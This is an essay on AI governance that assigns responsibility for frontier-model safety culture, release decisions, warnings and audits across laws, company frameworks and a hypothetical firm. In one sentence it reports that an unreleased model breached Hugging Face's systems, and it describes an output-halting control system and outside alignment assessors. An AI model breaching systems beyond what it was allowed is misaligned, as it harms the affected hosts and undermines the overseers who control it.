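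Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, but the code doesn't assign this task to any particular post. It does list signs of such a culture, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. The invented company's bonus for releasing on time would count against it, and an inspector could discover the bonus without guessing what anyone believed about safety.

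California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, which must cover models that only the company's own staff use. Each company describes its own internal governance and decides who does what. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

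Companies that can be fined for breaking their safety promises have an incentive to be vague about who is responsible. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise that "the head of safety will approve every release" than a promise of "appropriate governance".

SB 53 is more specific about warnings. Large developers must give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger. They must give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the anomaly in the invented case pointed to a danger of that kind, the engineer could have bypassed the line manager. But a quarterly update might reach the directors weeks after the release.

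New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Even the original duty was narrower than responsibility for safety culture, because a company can follow its safety protocol exactly while its staff are afraid to question it.

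### Who decides on release

The table compares OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025, with the policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had that year.

| Company | Who decides on release | Who can stop it | Anyone named for culture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The same person, or the board by reversing the decision | No |
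| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, by withholding approval | No, the officer answers for the safety policy |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, such as one of the company's safety councils | The same body, by rejecting the safety case | No |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive or designate all final decisions, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or designate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group.

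OpenAI's arrangement avoids one form of the problem of many hands, because somebody always has to approve the release. A chief executive with these powers cannot say, as the invented company's chief executive can, that the other three members had enough votes to go ahead anyway. The arrangement is less likely to produce objections, since the advisers owe their places to the person they advise. It also leaves open whether a chief executive who designates someone else to decide still answers for the decision, as Ireland's bank rules would require.

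The board's safety committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Directors can use these powers only if they hear about a problem in time. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. With such a right, the engineer in the invented case could have checked whether the anomaly had reached the committee.

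Among these companies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to the named officer in the bank rules. Under the 2025 policy, the officer approved decisions on training and release, oversaw whether the policy had enough resources, and received reports that the company was not following it. The officer and the chief executive had to tell the board before going ahead with training or release. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the knowledge for it, but he was not independent of the research because he was one of its senior leaders.

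Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required whichever corporate body was appropriate to find a model's safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Having to persuade several people is a useful check, but an outsider who wanted to know who approved a particular model would first have to find out which body had met and who was on it.

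### OpenAI's arrangements in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the European code and SB 53. OpenAI (2026) described the first document as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the new framework, two companies in the group hold the legal duties. OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited answers for compliance with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

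A collectivist would find this natural, since the law treats each company as able to have duties and fail to meet them. An individualist would ask what the Irish directors can do. They can fairly answer for oversight only if they receive test results before a launch and can delay it in Europe.

Seven parties may propose changes to the framework, including the advisory group, the head of safety systems, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Few are required to, so each could reasonably leave it to the others. OpenAI reduces this risk by having its legal department oversee updates and by requiring an assessment at least once a year. The legal department is well placed to spot new laws, but it is probably not the best group to detect that engineers have stopped reporting bad news.

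In August, OpenAI denied a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports the company's reply that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. On both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject. Constantin worried that no single team had an overview of the risks any more.

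One head of safety can supply that overview. It helps that the public now knows who this is, since OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversees this work. But the *Preparedness Framework* gives release decisions to the chief executive or a designate, so the head of safety's power depends on whether the chief executive listens to them or delegates the decision to them.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

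### Who can stop a model before release

A model can do harm before anyone votes on releasing it. In one of the events behind OpenAI's rewrite, a model the company had not yet released breached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No vote by a release committee could have prevented this, so somebody also has to answer for training and testing.

The *Preparedness Framework* covers part of this period, because a model at the level Astra reached needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, went further by proposing to require structured safety documentation before the company continues any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working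 on a framework for these practices.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and public release. Models must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. Two reviews make it harder for a risky model to get through on a single vote, provided that the second reviewers do not just assume the first review was thorough.

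OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the most concrete new power, a central technical system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the system itself fails, and in that case the stop doesn't depend on anyone's courage or attention.

In every other case, a person or a monitoring system has to start the process. An engineer who sees an alert during an expensive training run at night needs to know whether they have the authority to stop it, and that a false alarm will not damage their career. If only an executive can give the order and that executive is asleep, the 35-second figure overstates how quickly the company can stop a model.

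### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies at the end of 2025. They drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored each company on every criterion. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% overall, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

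The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is what a company would score if it matched the best company on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, which is encouraging in that companies can improve governance without new science. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI, but a company can still appoint a risk officer or let internal auditors examine its tests. Usually, at least one competitor has already promised to take each of these steps.

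Few companies had promised all of these roles. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

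Risk culture is one of six headings under governance, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency, so the governance score alone is a poor guide to culture. A company could raise its score considerably by hiring auditors and publishing more, even if its engineers were still afraid to report an anomaly.

The scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment may not reflect what a company does, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with an excellent safety officer but a two-page policy would score badly. The benchmark is also based on the assumption that AI companies should be organised much like banks and nuclear operators. That seems reasonable for deciding who may stop a release, but less obviously reasonable for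 measuring risks that no other industry has faced.

OpenAI's governance framework and its three-stage safeguards came later, so the scores do not reflect them. Later changes are not necessarily improvements, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

### Why naming someone does not install a culture

A company that scored badly might buy a safety-culture programme and appoint someone to run it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title refers to the area under the curve, a common measure of model performance. They argue that a model that performs well can still be part of a dangerous system. They also complain that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install, a comparison they borrow from Silbey.

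On their account, culture affects which actions seem possible and legitimate, but it does not carry them out. In a good culture, a junior pilot may feel free to override a captain who is making a mistake. The override's success depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delay or a cancelled flight to avoid a crash. If staff have to argue the point each time, the person worried about this week's deadline will often win.

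This is a reason not to rely on job titles alone, though companies can still give people titles. Kroll and colleagues list senior posts for safety staff among the measures that can help. They also report that organisations with unusually good safety records spread safety duties widely while making it clear who answers for each decision. The nuclear standards spread duties for safety culture widely but did not make it clear who answers for each decision about it.

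They are equally cautious about appointing an official critic. In experiments, asking one team member to play devil's advocate had limited effects when colleagues could tell the dissent was not genuine. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The invented company's head of safety had expertise but only one of the seven votes held by the committee's four members, and so could at most try to persuade the other three.

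Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can find a danger and still do nothing useful about it. Its risk department ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The people whose job was to look for the problem had found it, so another reminder to care about risk would have added little.

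Another of their examples closely resembles the invented company's shortened test. The US Navy cut the scope and length of a maintenance overhaul on the submarine *USS Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and the submarine was later lost. Investigators have never agreed on why it sank, which weakens the example. Learning from disasters is also difficult in general, because plenty of organisations rush their work and suppress bad news for years without an accident, and nobody writes case studies about them. The cases make it plausible that these habits are dangerous, but we can't judge from them how dangerous they are.

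AI companies face some difficulties of their own in building a safety culture. In 2023, David Manheim pointed to disagreement about which risks matter most, the lack of standard safety practices, and the general difficulty of changing a culture. The disagreement is particularly awkward for a named officer, because telling staff to put safety first doesn't tell them what to do when they have different risks in mind. Everyone at a nuclear plant agrees that radiation must not escape, but at an AI company one engineer may worry about biological weapons and another about unfair treatment of loan applicants, while a third thinks both are exaggerating.

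Standard practices would help to settle such disagreements. The invented company's one-week test looks bad mainly because the company had planned four weeks. If it had planned one week from the start, an inspector would have had little to compare the test with. Nobody can answer for staying within a risk limit until someone with authority has set it. European and Californian rules have made companies write more down since 2023, but all 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

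### Dividing the duties at the invented company

The table below shows one way the invented company could divide these duties. It does not summarise any law, and a smaller company would have to combine some of the posts.

| Duty | Holder | Power the holder needs | Evidence that it was done | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on release | Chief executive | To refuse or delay any release | A signed decision listing the tests run and the warnings still open | Committee members answer for their own advice and votes |
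| Block a release after incomplete tests | Head of safety | A veto that only the board can override, in writing | A record of every block and every override | Anyone may ask for a block |
| Manage risks from building and testing the model | Head of research | Staff, computing time and control of the test schedule | Test logs that match the plan, or a written reason for each change | Engineers answer for careful testing |
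| Manage risks from how customers use the model | Head of product | To restrict features and customers | Records of misuse and of what the company changed | Sales and support staff report problems |
| Pass on warnings | The line manager who receives them | Direct access to the committee | A dated reply to each warning | Engineers raise a warning again if nobody replies |
| Monitor the release process | A separate overseer with no vote or release bonus | Access to all records, all staff and the board | A list of defects found, with what happened to each | Everyone reports defects they notice |
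| Look after safety culture from day to day | Chief executive | Control of budgets, promotions and staffing | Changes made after surveys and near misses | Each manager answers for their own area |
| Lead the board on culture and pay | A non-executive director | To put both subjects on the agenda and demand information | Minutes, and bonus terms that do not reward haste | The whole board approves the terms |

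The separate overseer holds design responsibility. If AI agents run some of the tests, the head of research should also name someone to check that the agents tested the whole system, since teams of agents can fail to do so.

The veto is the biggest change from the original committee, because the head of safety could no longer claim that one vote would have changed nothing. An overcautious head of safety could hold up useful products, so the board can override the veto, but it must do so in its own name.

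Collectivists would want another row in the table, with the company itself as the holder. They think it has duties that cannot be assigned to any post, such as apologising to victims, paying them and keeping its promises after the people who made them have left. They might also add List's proposal for a licence, with proof of working decision procedures as the evidence.

Individualists could accept nearly all the holders but would interpret the last column differently. To Ludwig, a "shared" duty is only a set of duties that particular people have, and the board's approval of a bonus consists of what each director did. The company should therefore record how each director voted. An individualist would also want the name of whoever held each post on the day of the release, rather than just a job title.

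Dekker and Leveson would start with the column on powers, because people given a duty without the means to carry it out can be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. They would also worry that if every dated reply to a warning could be used as evidence in a disciplinary hearing, managers would soon write their replies to protect themselves. They would add a separate investigation procedure, with its own panel, and use most of the records to redesign the work.

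Supporters of a named officer would keep the table roughly as it is, but they could disagree about who should answer for culture. The bank regulators would accept the chief executive and a non-executive director doing so as part of their existing posts. Thompson would probably put more weight on the overseer, because that post is new and has no other purpose. The disagreement matters most when money is short, because a company that followed the regulators could drop the overseer and still have someone to answer for culture, while Thompson would regard the overseer as the last post to cut.

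### Regulators and outside assessors

People outside the company must hold some duties, because the company itself needs to be checked. The AI Office in Brussels and the attorney general of California can read a company's framework, ask whether the company followed it and seek a fine if it did not. A regulator that only collects frameworks has not checked the company. For the invented company, any official with the original plan and the test log could ask the most useful question, which is why the test took one week.

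Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. Officials who approve a customer take on some responsibility for that choice. If they should have known the customer was dangerous, they are to blame for approving it, but this doesn't reduce the company's blame for whatever it knew.

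Outside assessors can examine what regulators lack the time or expertise to examine. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements' rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes should help the assessors stay independent.

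NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get. This affects blame as well as safety, because an assessor cannot fairly answer for missing a danger in records they were not allowed to see. The company should not cite that assessor's silence as reassurance. OpenAI also runs the programme itself. Thompson's remedy for the credit-rating agencies would work here too, with an independent board assigning assessors to companies based on the assessors' past performance.

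Competition creates a further duty that no company can carry out alone, which is to maintain safety standards across the industry. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, disclose the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than its rival. Those are sensible limits for one company. But Stelling and colleagues point out that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry while each company truthfully says that it only followed the others. Only governments have the authority to hold all of them to a standard.

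### Investors and business customers

Investors know less than regulators but can have more influence over directors and their pay. A fund with a seat on the invented company's board could have asked whether any bonus depended on the release date. It would share the blame if it had pressed for such a bonus. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension has neither the information nor the votes, and owes much less. Large investors now have a weaker excuse for ignorance, because they can easily check published assessments to see whether a company has a risk officer or an internal audit of its safety work.

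Business customers know what the model will be used for, which the developer often does not. Kroll and colleagues describe a hospital chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not have. The nurse who has to check its advice gets the blame for missing the error, but may not have had the time or information to catch it. A hospital that buys such a system should name someone who tests it on the hospital's own cases and can switch it off. It should also give nurses enough time to check the advice, or stop counting their check as a safeguard.

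A customer cannot test everything or discover on its own that a developer cut a test from four weeks to one, but the contract can require the developer to disclose such changes. A large customer that asks for this before signing may get an answer that the developer's own engineer could not get.
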